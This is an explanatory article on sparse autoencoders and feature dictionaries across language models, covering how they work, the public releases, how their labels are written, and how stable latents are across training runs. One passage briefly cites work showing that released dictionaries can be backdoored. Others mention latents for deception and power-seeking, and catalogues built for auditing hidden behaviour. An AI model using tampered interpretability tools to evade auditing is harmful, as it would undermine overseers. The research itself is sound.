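# Taxonomies of learned features across AI models

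## What is a learned feature, and why catalogue features across models?

A learned feature is a property that a neural network comes to represent internally through training, such as that a passage is in French, that a word names a nationality, or that a request is one to refuse. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part acts on the next, to improve its predictions, and features form because they help with this. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings, look for these features and the computations that connect them. They usually study one model at a time and start again with each new one. Some now propose cataloguing features across many models, much as zoologists catalogue organs and bones across species.

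### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers pass information through one running vector per token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in. Attention layers consist of heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which hold the network's ordinary neurons, work on one token at a time.

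The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Its individual coordinates carry no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically but has different numbers at every coordinate. So there is no point in comparing coordinate 17 in one model with coordinate 17 in another. A catalogue has to record directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates, and a direction in one model's space has no ready-made counterpart in another's.

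### How a model holds more features than dimensions

Researchers usually work from the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. The best-known illustration comes from older work on word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

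Features often share neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle visual property common to all three and concluded that there was none. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated things, is called polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case. Two independent features, *f*₁ and *f*₂, are each present (value 1) with probability *p* and otherwise absent (value 0), and the network stores both in a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. It recovers the first feature as *h* if *h* is positive and as zero otherwise, and recovers the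 second in the same way from −*h*. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and *h* is zero. That happens with probability *p*², so the average squared error on each feature is *p*². Each feature has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the unexplained share of the variance is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about 1 per cent for a feature present one time in a hundred and 43 per cent for one present three times in ten.

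The method works because the features are sparse (rarely present) and the readout cuts off negative values. Without that cut-off, the best linear readout recovers only half the variance, no matter how rare the features are.

Larger spaces can also hold more features than they have dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. The drawback is interference, because reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that networks can learn such arrangements in training. They trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three.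 At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The networks were tiny and the data synthetic, and the researchers wrote that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. But if superposition is common in real models, neurons are the wrong things to list, and researchers need a way to recover the directions.

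### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

The most widely used tool for finding learned features is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of many thousands. Each unit is called a latent, and the full set is called a dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with four steps.

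1. The encoder, a matrix *E*, turns an activation *x* into one score per latent. (It first subtracts a learned offset *b*.)
2. TopK selection keeps the *k* highest scores and sets all the others to zero: *z* = TopK(*E*(*x* − *b*)).
3. The decoder, a matrix *D*, has one column for each latent, its decoder direction. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results: *x̂* = *Dz* + *b*.
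4. The loss is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². Training adjusts *E*, *D* and *b* to make it small over a very large number of activations.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose we have a three-dimensional activation *x* = (3.4, 3.7, 2), a dictionary of six latents, and *k* = 2. For simplicity, the offset is zero, and the encoder scores each latent by the dot product of *x* with that latent's decoder direction.

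| Latent | Decoder direction | Encoder score | Value after TopK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, −1) | −2 | 0 |

Only latents 1 and 3 remain active. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). The error is (0.4, −0.3, 0) and the loss is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, less than 1 per cent of the activation's squared length of 29.25. If latent 1 stands for French text and latent 3 for nationality terms, the sparse description of this token is "strongly French, and to a lesser degree a nationality". Neither property could be read from the first coordinate alone, because four of the six latents contribute to it.

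The loss has no term for meaning. After training, a researcher, or more often another language model, reads the texts on which a latent is active and writes a short label for it.

Instead of a TopK step, earlier sparse autoencoders set negative scores to zero and added a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the latents' values. This also produces sparsity, but it pushes every value towards zero, including those that should be large, and λ needs tuning. Both kinds of autoencoder can have dead latents, which stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents were dead without countermeasures. Countermeasures reduced this to 7 per cent in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents and was trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4 over 40 billion tokens.

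Even very large dictionaries leave a good deal out. When the same team replaced the real activation in GPT-4 with the reconstruction, the model's predictions were only as good as they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance.

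### A latent is not yet a feature

One of those latents responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. Templeton and colleagues call such units "features", as does much of the literature. This usage is convenient, but it assumes that the dictionary's latents match the model's own features. Researchers train the dictionary after the model and choose its size and *k*, and a low loss does not guarantee a match. For example, one feature of the model may be split among several latents. Shi and colleagues therefore reserve "latent" for the unit, because the method is supposed to establish that the unit is a feature, and the name should not assume it.

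They also rank the claims one might make about a feature. The weakest is that the activation contains some information about a property. Stronger claims are that a given kind of readout can recover the property accurately, that the method has found the model's own direction for it, and that the model still behaves normally when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Next is the claim that changing the feature changes behaviour by the route the researcher has in mind, which one can test by steering (adding or subtracting the direction while the model runs). The strongest claim is that the explanation correctly predicts cases nobody used to build it. Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for another. For example, a label can fit the example texts well even if the model never uses the direction.

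Researchers have no settled definition of a feature. In their toy-models paper, Elhage and colleagues considered three. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since it would count a mixture of cat and car as a feature on a par with cat. "Any property humans can understand" is too narrow, because a network that predicts protein structures might represent a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed yet. They leaned towards the third, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this was slightly circular. This definition also requires features to recur across networks, so a direction found in only one model would hardly count as a feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) takes a different approach and gives conditions under which an efficient sparse dictionary for a set of inputs is unique.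 Under those conditions, the dictionary's entries would be more than a by-product of the fitting.

### Circuits

Features matter because the network computes with them. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. For example, a car detector in InceptionV1 combines windows in the upper part of its field of view with wheels in the lower part. The standard example in language models is the induction head, which completes a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a passage mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later repeats "Ada". In an earlier layer, one attention head has copied some information about each token into the representation of the next, so the representation of "Lovelace" includes information about "Ada". In a later layer, a second head uses this information at the second "Ada" to attend to "Lovelace" and raise its probability as the next token.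 The circuit needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, "Lovelace" and the second "Ada" have no information in common until the first head supplies it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head purely by its behavior on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence, and make the model more likely to predict that token next. Because the definition does not depend on any particular model's weights, it can be applied to any transformer, and they used it in a study of 34.

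### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues made three claims in a 2020 essay. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as features. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), a comparison with neuroscience, still lists these as the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability. Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They compared the claims to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology, while the third was badly wrong.

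Circuits research could continue if the third claim, universality, turned out to be false, but it would be a different kind of work. Olah and colleagues compare this to biology, asking whether anyone would study much beyond humans and a few domestic animals if every species had a completely unrelated anatomy. If universality is true in its strongest form, researchers can build a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for model after model. If it is mostly false, they must pick a handful of socially important models, study each one afresh, and hope that developers stop replacing them every year. The essay also allows for intermediate cases, where only some lessons transfer between models.

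It also set a demanding standard of proof. Correlated activity does not show that two networks share a feature, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same pictures. To show that they share a circuit, one would want to find corresponding features over several layers of each network, and then the same pattern of weights between those features.

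### The proposal

A catalogue of features across models would give each feature a fixed identity, a description, and a list of the models that have it. Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not provide this. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of code models, notes that each dictionary is specific to its model, so latent 500 in one need not correspond to latent 500 in another.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) illustrates what a catalogue entry could look like. It translates the activations of four language models into a common space and trains a single sparse autoencoder there, with 32,768 latents. Latent 19353 responds to a variety of nationality terms in several models, including OLMo, which was not used to train the autoencoder. The catalogue entry would include the latent's number, the description "nationality terms", and the list of models in which it responds this way.

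*SharedSAE* (2026) likewise keeps one set of latents and descriptions frozen when adding a new model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the full proposal. It trains a dictionary jointly on a reference panel of already studied models that serve as the standard of comparison, and interprets that dictionary once. It then attaches a new model to the existing entries and uses a second dictionary to collect whatever those entries do not cover.

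For such a catalogue to work, four things have to be true.

- Its entries must be reproducible. Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, and if a second run on the same model yields different latents, an entry may record little more than an accident of the first run.
- Matches between models must be real. Two latents that share a label, or that tend to be active on the same texts, may still do different jobs, like the fur detector and the dog detector.
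- The kinds into which it sorts entries must not be arbitrary. Biologists can separate organs with a common ancestry from organs that merely serve the same purpose, and a taxonomy of features needs some comparable ground for its groupings.
- The results must be useful. Someone checking a new model for dangerous or hidden behaviour has to learn something from the catalogue that a study of that model alone would miss, or learn the same thing for less work.

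## Which feature dictionaries have been released, and what does an entry contain?

Open feature dictionaries exist for dozens of language models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Nearly all are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each dictionary covers one layer, or one set of layers, in one model.

### From Microscope to Gemma Scope 2

Researchers were publishing networks' internals unit by unit before the sparse autoencoder. OpenAI Microscope, a website from 2020, showed pictures that strongly activate the neurons of several well-known image classifiers. Its entries were neurons, so many of them were polysemantic. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) announced a suite of sparse autoencoders for language models. The suite covered every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Later that year, the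 OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which is much larger, in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) described it as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab up to then and said that producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. The release covers Gemma 3 at five sizes (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B), each in pretrained and chat versions.

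The *Gemma Scope 2* technical report (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes sparse autoencoders at three sites in every layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. Each site has dictionaries of 16K and 256K latents (K is 1,024), at two levels of sparsity. At four layers in each model, at 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of its depth, the residual stream has dictionaries of four widths, up to about a million latents, at three levels of sparsity. Anyone who wants a list of the features at one of these points therefore has to choose among twelve dictionaries. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page recommends 64K or 256K latents for most purposes, with 30 to 60 of them active on a token.

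These dictionaries use JumpReLU instead of TopK. Each latent has its own learned threshold. A score above the threshold stays the same, and a lower score becomes zero. With a threshold of 1, a score of 5 stays at 5 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0. The number of active latents can therefore vary from token to token, whereas TopK fixes it at *k*.

McDougall and colleagues made each chat model's dictionary by further training the pretrained model's dictionary on conversations made up of real users' prompts and Gemma's own replies.

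### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders. The latents of a sparse autoencoder describe what is present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder takes the vector *x* that enters an MLP layer and learns to predict the vector that comes out. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has an encoder, a sparsity rule and a decoder, but its loss is ‖MLP(*x*) − *ŷ*‖², where *ŷ* is its prediction. The trained transcoder serves as a sparse substitute for the MLP layer.

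This makes circuits easier to trace. If a researcher replaces each MLP with a transcoder and holds the attention patterns and the rescaling before each layer fixed, the direct path from one latent to a later one is linear. If a latent in layer 5 has value *a* and decoder direction *d*, and a latent in layer 8 has encoder vector *e*, the first adds *a*(*d* · *e*) to the second's score. For example, if *a* = 4 and *d* · *e* = 0.5, it adds 2. The original MLPs don't allow such a simple sum, because every neuron mixes many inputs before its non-linear step.

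Some of what an MLP layer computes is linear. Skip transcoders handle that part with a separate linear map from input to output, so the latents only have to capture the rest. In McDougall and colleagues' tests, adding this map improved reconstruction at the same sparsity.

A model may also spread one feature over several layers, and separate dictionaries for each layer then describe it incompletely. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one entry can cover the whole feature. On an example prompt, McDougall and colleagues needed fewer cross-layer latents than single-layer ones to account for a given share of the influence on the model's prediction. The drawback is that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. Gemma Scope 2 has cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and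 1B models. It has crosscoders for all five model sizes. These are dictionaries trained on several layers at once, in this case on the residual stream at the four selected layers.

Open transcoders now exist for Llama and Qwen3 models as well, but they may not always find something new. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". A feature that just copies one of the MLP's neurons adds little to a list of those neurons.

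### Qwen-Scope and other recent releases

Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* in May 2026, with 14 groups of sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Each group contains one dictionary for every layer, for a total of 544 dictionaries and about 37 million latents.

It is narrower in scope than Gemma Scope 2, with only residual-stream autoencoders and no transcoders. Six of the seven models are pretrained versions, and the other, Qwen3.5-27B, is the chat version. The dictionaries use TopK with *k* at 50 or 100, and most have 16 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. The mixture-of-experts models also have a set with 64 times as many. In those models the narrow dictionaries use *k* = 50 and the wide ones *k* = 100, so comparing them cannot separate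 the effect of width from that of sparsity. The team presents the suite mainly as a development tool, for example to stop a model from switching to Chinese partway through an English answer.

Several releases cover reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two dictionaries for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, one from general reasoning text and the other from mathematics. Few researchers can run a model of that size, so Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* also includes databases of the texts that activate each latent most. OpenMOSS released Llama Scope R1 for a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and the researcher Andy Arditi did the same for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The dictionaries that David Chanin made for Google's Gemma 4 in June 2026 are among the newest.

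| Release | Models | Where in the model | Latents per dictionary | Kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | Three sites, every layer of 2B and 9B | 16K and up | Sparse autoencoders |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer | 32K, 128K | Sparse autoencoders, transcoders |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 270M to 27B, pretrained and chat | Three sites, every layer | 16K to 1M | Sparse autoencoders, transcoders, crosscoders; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
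| BlueLightAI (2025) | Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | MLPs, across layers | 16K or 20K per layer | Cross-layer transcoders |
| Llama Scope R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Residual stream | 32K | Sparse autoencoders |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream, every layer | 32K to 128K | Sparse autoencoders |
| Gemma 4 SAEs (2026) | Gemma 4, several sizes | Residual stream | 65K, 131K | Sparse autoencoders |

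Most people read these dictionaries on Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by Johnny Lin. It lists 40 models, counting pretrained and chat versions separately, and lets users search 50 million latents and other vectors. The site also hosts other tools, so a listed model may not have a dictionary.

A hosted catalogue can disappear. Goodfire offered an interactive map of features in Llama 3.3 70B but has deprecated the interface, according to a February 2026 note on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. The dictionary is still available because Goodfire had released the weights and Neuronpedia had added them. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that someone can tamper with a released dictionary, so it matters where a copy comes from.

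### One entry, field by field

One example is the Neuronpedia entry for latent 6159 in the Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. The entry's address gives the model, the dictionary and then the index, 6159, which is the latent's position among the dictionary's 16,384 latents.

The next field holds the top activating examples. To find them, Neuronpedia ran 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each through the model and kept the passages where the latent was most active, marking its activation on each token. The examples in Templeton and colleagues' entry for the Golden Gate Bridge include a passage about someone hoping "to see the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset" and a remark that the bridge "was protected at all times".

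Latent 6159 has an activation frequency of 0.068 per cent, or roughly one token in 1,500. At that rate, it would activate on about 3,200 of the 4.7 million tokens in those prompts.

The label reads: instances of the word "crash" and its variations. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote it.

The last field lists output effects, the tokens that the decoder direction would make more or less likely if added just before the model's final step. For this latent, the top tokens are "crash" (+2.22) and "crashes" (+1.97). These numbers don't include the effects of later layers. At layer 3, the residual stream still holds much of the current word's vector, and Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input words and to score output words. The list may therefore show only that the direction resembles the vector for "crash", not that the model is about to write it.

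Researchers can use this field to sort latents automatically. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a study of how models produce rhymes, grouped latents in six open cross-layer transcoders by rhyme, by looking up the pronunciation of the words that each latent promotes most. These groups could then be switched on or off.

The fields do not always support each other. One Neuronpedia entry for the chat version of Gemma 3 27B has the label "phishing emails and websites". The tokens it promotes most include an Arabic letter and the fragments "ara" and "cú", which have no obvious connection to phishing, so only the activating texts can justify the label.

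### How labels are written and scored

Language models write the labels because nobody could read the examples for millions of latents. A labelling method on Neuronpedia shows the model 24 tokens around each activation peak, the token at the peak, and the ten tokens the latent promotes most.

Different labeling methods can produce different labels for the same latent. Neuronpedia labels latent 20156 in a dictionary for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B as both "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" and "dashboard". Only the second label implies that the latent should respond to a car's dashboard.

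A label is useful if it lets someone predict where the latent will be active. OpenAI introduced a test of this for neurons in 2023. A language model sees only the label and some text, and guesses how strongly the neuron will activate on each token. The score depends on how well the guesses track the real activations. Ideally, the text was not used to write the label, since a label can fit the examples it was based on by accident.

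McDougall and colleagues used a simpler version. They gave a language model a label and a shuffled list of passages, and asked it which passages activate the latent. If half the passages activate it, guessing would score about 50% and a perfect label would score 100%. A label can score well even if it is much too broad. For a latent that activates on software dashboards, the label "computing" would be enough to pick out the right passages if the rest were recipes and sports reports.

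Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate how well a description fits the text on which a latent is active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the latent "cleanly identifies the activating text"). These ratings don't measure how often the latent is inactive on text that fits the description, so a latent that responded to only one in ten mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge could still get a 3 every time.

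It is hard to say how often the labels are good. Scoring is optional on Neuronpedia, and the phishing entry, for example, has no score. McDougall and colleagues found slightly better scores for latents that activate rarely than for those that activate often, but they noted that the field has not agreed on a reliable measure of quality for a dictionary or its latents.

Some labelling failures are easy to spot, such as a label for a Qwen3.5 4B latent on Neuronpedia that includes the labelling model's own working and ends with the proposal "adjective followed by noun". Other faulty labels look reasonable. Jakob Hansen, exploring a GPT-2 dictionary, found a large group of latents that respond to the previous token, and reported that the automatic labels mostly misinterpret them. When the peak activation is marked on one word, a labeller will naturally describe that word, even if the word before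 it caused the activation.

Labels also change. In November 2025, Neuronpedia used a different method to relabel many Gemma Scope latents. The latents themselves did not change, so anyone who cites an entry by its label needs to record the date they read it.

### What Anthropic published about Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known catalogue covers a closed model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues made three dictionaries for it, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The share of dead latents rose from 2 per cent in the smallest dictionary to 65 per cent in the largest, leaving about 12 million live latents in the largest. They counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a few of the dead latents may represent very rare things.

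Many latents respond to one concept in several languages and also in images, although the dictionaries were trained only on text. Others respond both to a thing and to discussion of it, such as insecure code and an essay about insecure code. Templeton and colleagues also list latents for deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and bias, and changed the model's behaviour by steering with some of them. They warn readers not to read too much into the existence of such latents, because representing the concept of lying is different from lying.

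Readers could browse the texts that activate individual latents. Anthropic never released the weights of the model or the dictionaries, and the paper omits the model's size and the units on some plots for safety and competitive reasons. An outsider therefore cannot run a new text through the dictionary, test a label on it, or compare a latent's direction with one from another model, so a catalogue across models could include only descriptions of these latents.

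### Two atlases of cell models

Sparse autoencoders also work on models not trained on language. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, and their tokens are genes. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained TopK dictionaries on every layer of both models and published the resulting feature atlases on public websites. The atlases contain 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. These are totals of live latents across 18 and 12 layers, respectively, so a concept that appears in several layers can be counted more than once.

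The labels come from biology databases. For each latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activate it most and tested whether they overlap with a known gene set more than expected by chance. One latent in Geneformer's first layer responds most to CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK, and matches the cell cycle. In all, 52.4 per cent of the Geneformer latents and 31.0 per cent of the scGPT latents matched at least one known set. The two dictionaries differ in size and were trained on different cells, so the gap may not reflect a difference between the models.

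This supports a label better than a language model's impression of some examples, because the gene sets existed beforehand and the test has a known error rate. But the test can only match latents to biology already catalogued, and a match does not show that the model has learned how the genes affect each other. Kendiukhov checked the Geneformer latents against experiments that switched genes off one at a time. The latents responded specifically to the genes that a regulatory gene controls for only 3 of the 48 regulatory genes tested.

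### Entry 6159 in four dictionaries

The number 6159 illustrates how little an index means outside its own dictionary.

| Dictionary | Entry 6159 |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B, layer 3 | The word "crash" |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | Recognition and awards |
| Qwen-Scope, a Qwen3 model | Chinese-language text |
| Joseph Bloom's dictionary for GPT-2 small, layer 1 | No label |

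The order of latents in an ordinary sparse autoencoder depends on the random numbers at the start of training, because swapping two rows of the encoder and the same two columns of the decoder leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Some newer dictionaries, including Gemma Scope 2, use Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own. This tends to put more general latents first, but it does not assign a fixed number to a particular concept such as "crash".

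Each chat dictionary in Gemma Scope 2 began as a copy of the pretrained model's dictionary, so latents with the same number in both have a common origin, although further training may have changed what either responds to. Latents in dictionaries for models from different families have no such shared origin. Neuronpedia can search for similar labels across models, but the list of similar latents on an entry such as "crash" includes only latents from the same dictionary.

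## Does the same model yield the same features twice?

Two dictionaries trained on the same model contain some different latents, so re-sorting one won't make it match the other. Anyone comparing two models has to deal with this first. If retraining a dictionary on one model replaces half of its entries, a mismatch between two models may only reflect the random starting point of training. An entry that disappears on retraining also can't serve as a kind in a taxonomy, because there is nothing fixed to assign another model's features to.

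### Two runs, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired the latents of two runs one to one, so as to make the total similarity as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder directions. Two latents count as a shared feature if both pairings agree and the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. That is close in a space of hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular.)

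For a dictionary of 131K latents on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. For 32K latents on Pythia-160M, a small open research model, 42 per cent were shared. The feature pairs fell into two groups, those that matched closely and those with little in common.

With nine seeds, Paulo and Belrose still found that about 35 per cent of a run's latents had no match in any of the other eight runs. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero, so some latents would probably remain unmatched however many runs were added.

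Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One has the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which predicts its activity on new text with 87 per cent accuracy. The latent paired with it in the other run responds to characters inside longer words, and their similarity is 0.10. A single run can therefore miss an intelligible feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but should not be read as the list of features the model "truly" uses.

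According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so matches between them may be partly due to that seed.

### How often one latent comes back

Comparing two runs gives one number for a whole dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, wanted a number for each latent, so they trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64. They took one run as the anchor and estimated the reappearance probability of its latent *i* as

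*p̂ᵢ* = *Xᵢ* / *N*,

where *N* = 95 is the number of other runs and *Xᵢ* is the number of those that contain a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that of latent *i*. A latent that turns up in 57 of the 95 runs has a reappearance probability of 0.6.

The mean was about 0.75. This is higher than 30 or 42 per cent, but the results aren't directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, at a different site in a different model, and with smaller dictionaries. They call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their comparison of autoencoder types, 52 per cent of latents were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. In their comparison of models, the figures for the same layer and size were 45 and 8 per cent. Longer training didn't eliminate unstable latents, whose share levelled off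 at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable latents are active less often than stable ones (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent) and tend to respond to spelling. The word "substring" occurs in 39 per cent of the labels of unstable latents and 11 per cent of the labels of stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4 and 32 per cent respectively. A typical unstable latent responds to "wr" at the start of a word, and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the labels, GPT-5 sorted 100 of them into the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy.

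Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much each group matters to the model by removing either a set of stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for the unstable latents' weaker and rarer activity. They then put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the variance explained and made next-token prediction only slightly worse. Removing the stable latents did far more damage on both measures. Dropping every unstable entry from a catalogue would therefore do little harm to reconstruction, though a rare feature can matter to an auditor even if it contributes little to average prediction.

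### One plane, many sets of arrows

A latent may fail to reappear in a second run because that run missed its part of activation space altogether, or because it covered the same part with different directions. A drawing shows how the latter can happen.

Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same data perfectly without sharing any features. Suppose a dictionary has three directions, drawn as arrows of length 1 from the centre of a sheet of paper, pointing to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. You can reach any point on the sheet by going some distance along one arrow and then some distance along a neighbouring one, so with *k* = 2 the dictionary reconstructs everything in the plane perfectly. Turning all three arrows by 60 degrees, to 2, 6 and 10 o'clock, gives a second dictionary that does the same. But each new arrow is 60 degrees away from the nearest old one, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the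 three counts as recurring.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The directions of unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than those of the same number of stable latents, and the subspace they span in one run approximates the subspace in another well. The effect is weaker than in the drawing, since the unstable directions still have an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768.

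Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial case with known features. It had 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them pointing in all directions and 20 squeezed into a single plane. Sparse autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a plane is therefore enough to make latents unstable, though the researchers acknowledge that some unstable latents in real models may have other causes.

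Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in Pythia-70M, latents in crowded parts of a dictionary recurred more often than isolated ones. They had expected the crowded latents to be less stable, because directions there have room to rotate, and the result doesn't fit easily with the simplest version of this account. A crowded latent might match only because some neighbour happens to lie within 45 degrees, so they also checked which tokens activate the matched latents. The median correlation between a latent and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next-best match. Most matched latents therefore represent the same feature, and crowding alone doesn't make directions interchangeable.

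All three teams fed the data to every run in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes runs easier to match, so two laboratories that train their dictionaries separately should expect lower agreement than these figures.

### The sparsity rule matters

A tight limit on active latents can single out one dictionary where a loose limit leaves several tied. Suppose that every activation in the drawing lies exactly along 12, 4 or 8 o'clock. With *k* = 1, the first dictionary still has zero error. The second has to describe an activation of length 1 at 12 o'clock with a single arrow, at 2 or at 10, which leaves a squared error of at least 0.75. With *k* = 2, it can add those two arrows to get exactly the right vector, so its error is zero again.

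The measurements fit this. Here are some of the dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained at layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of *k*.

| Kind | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
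| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
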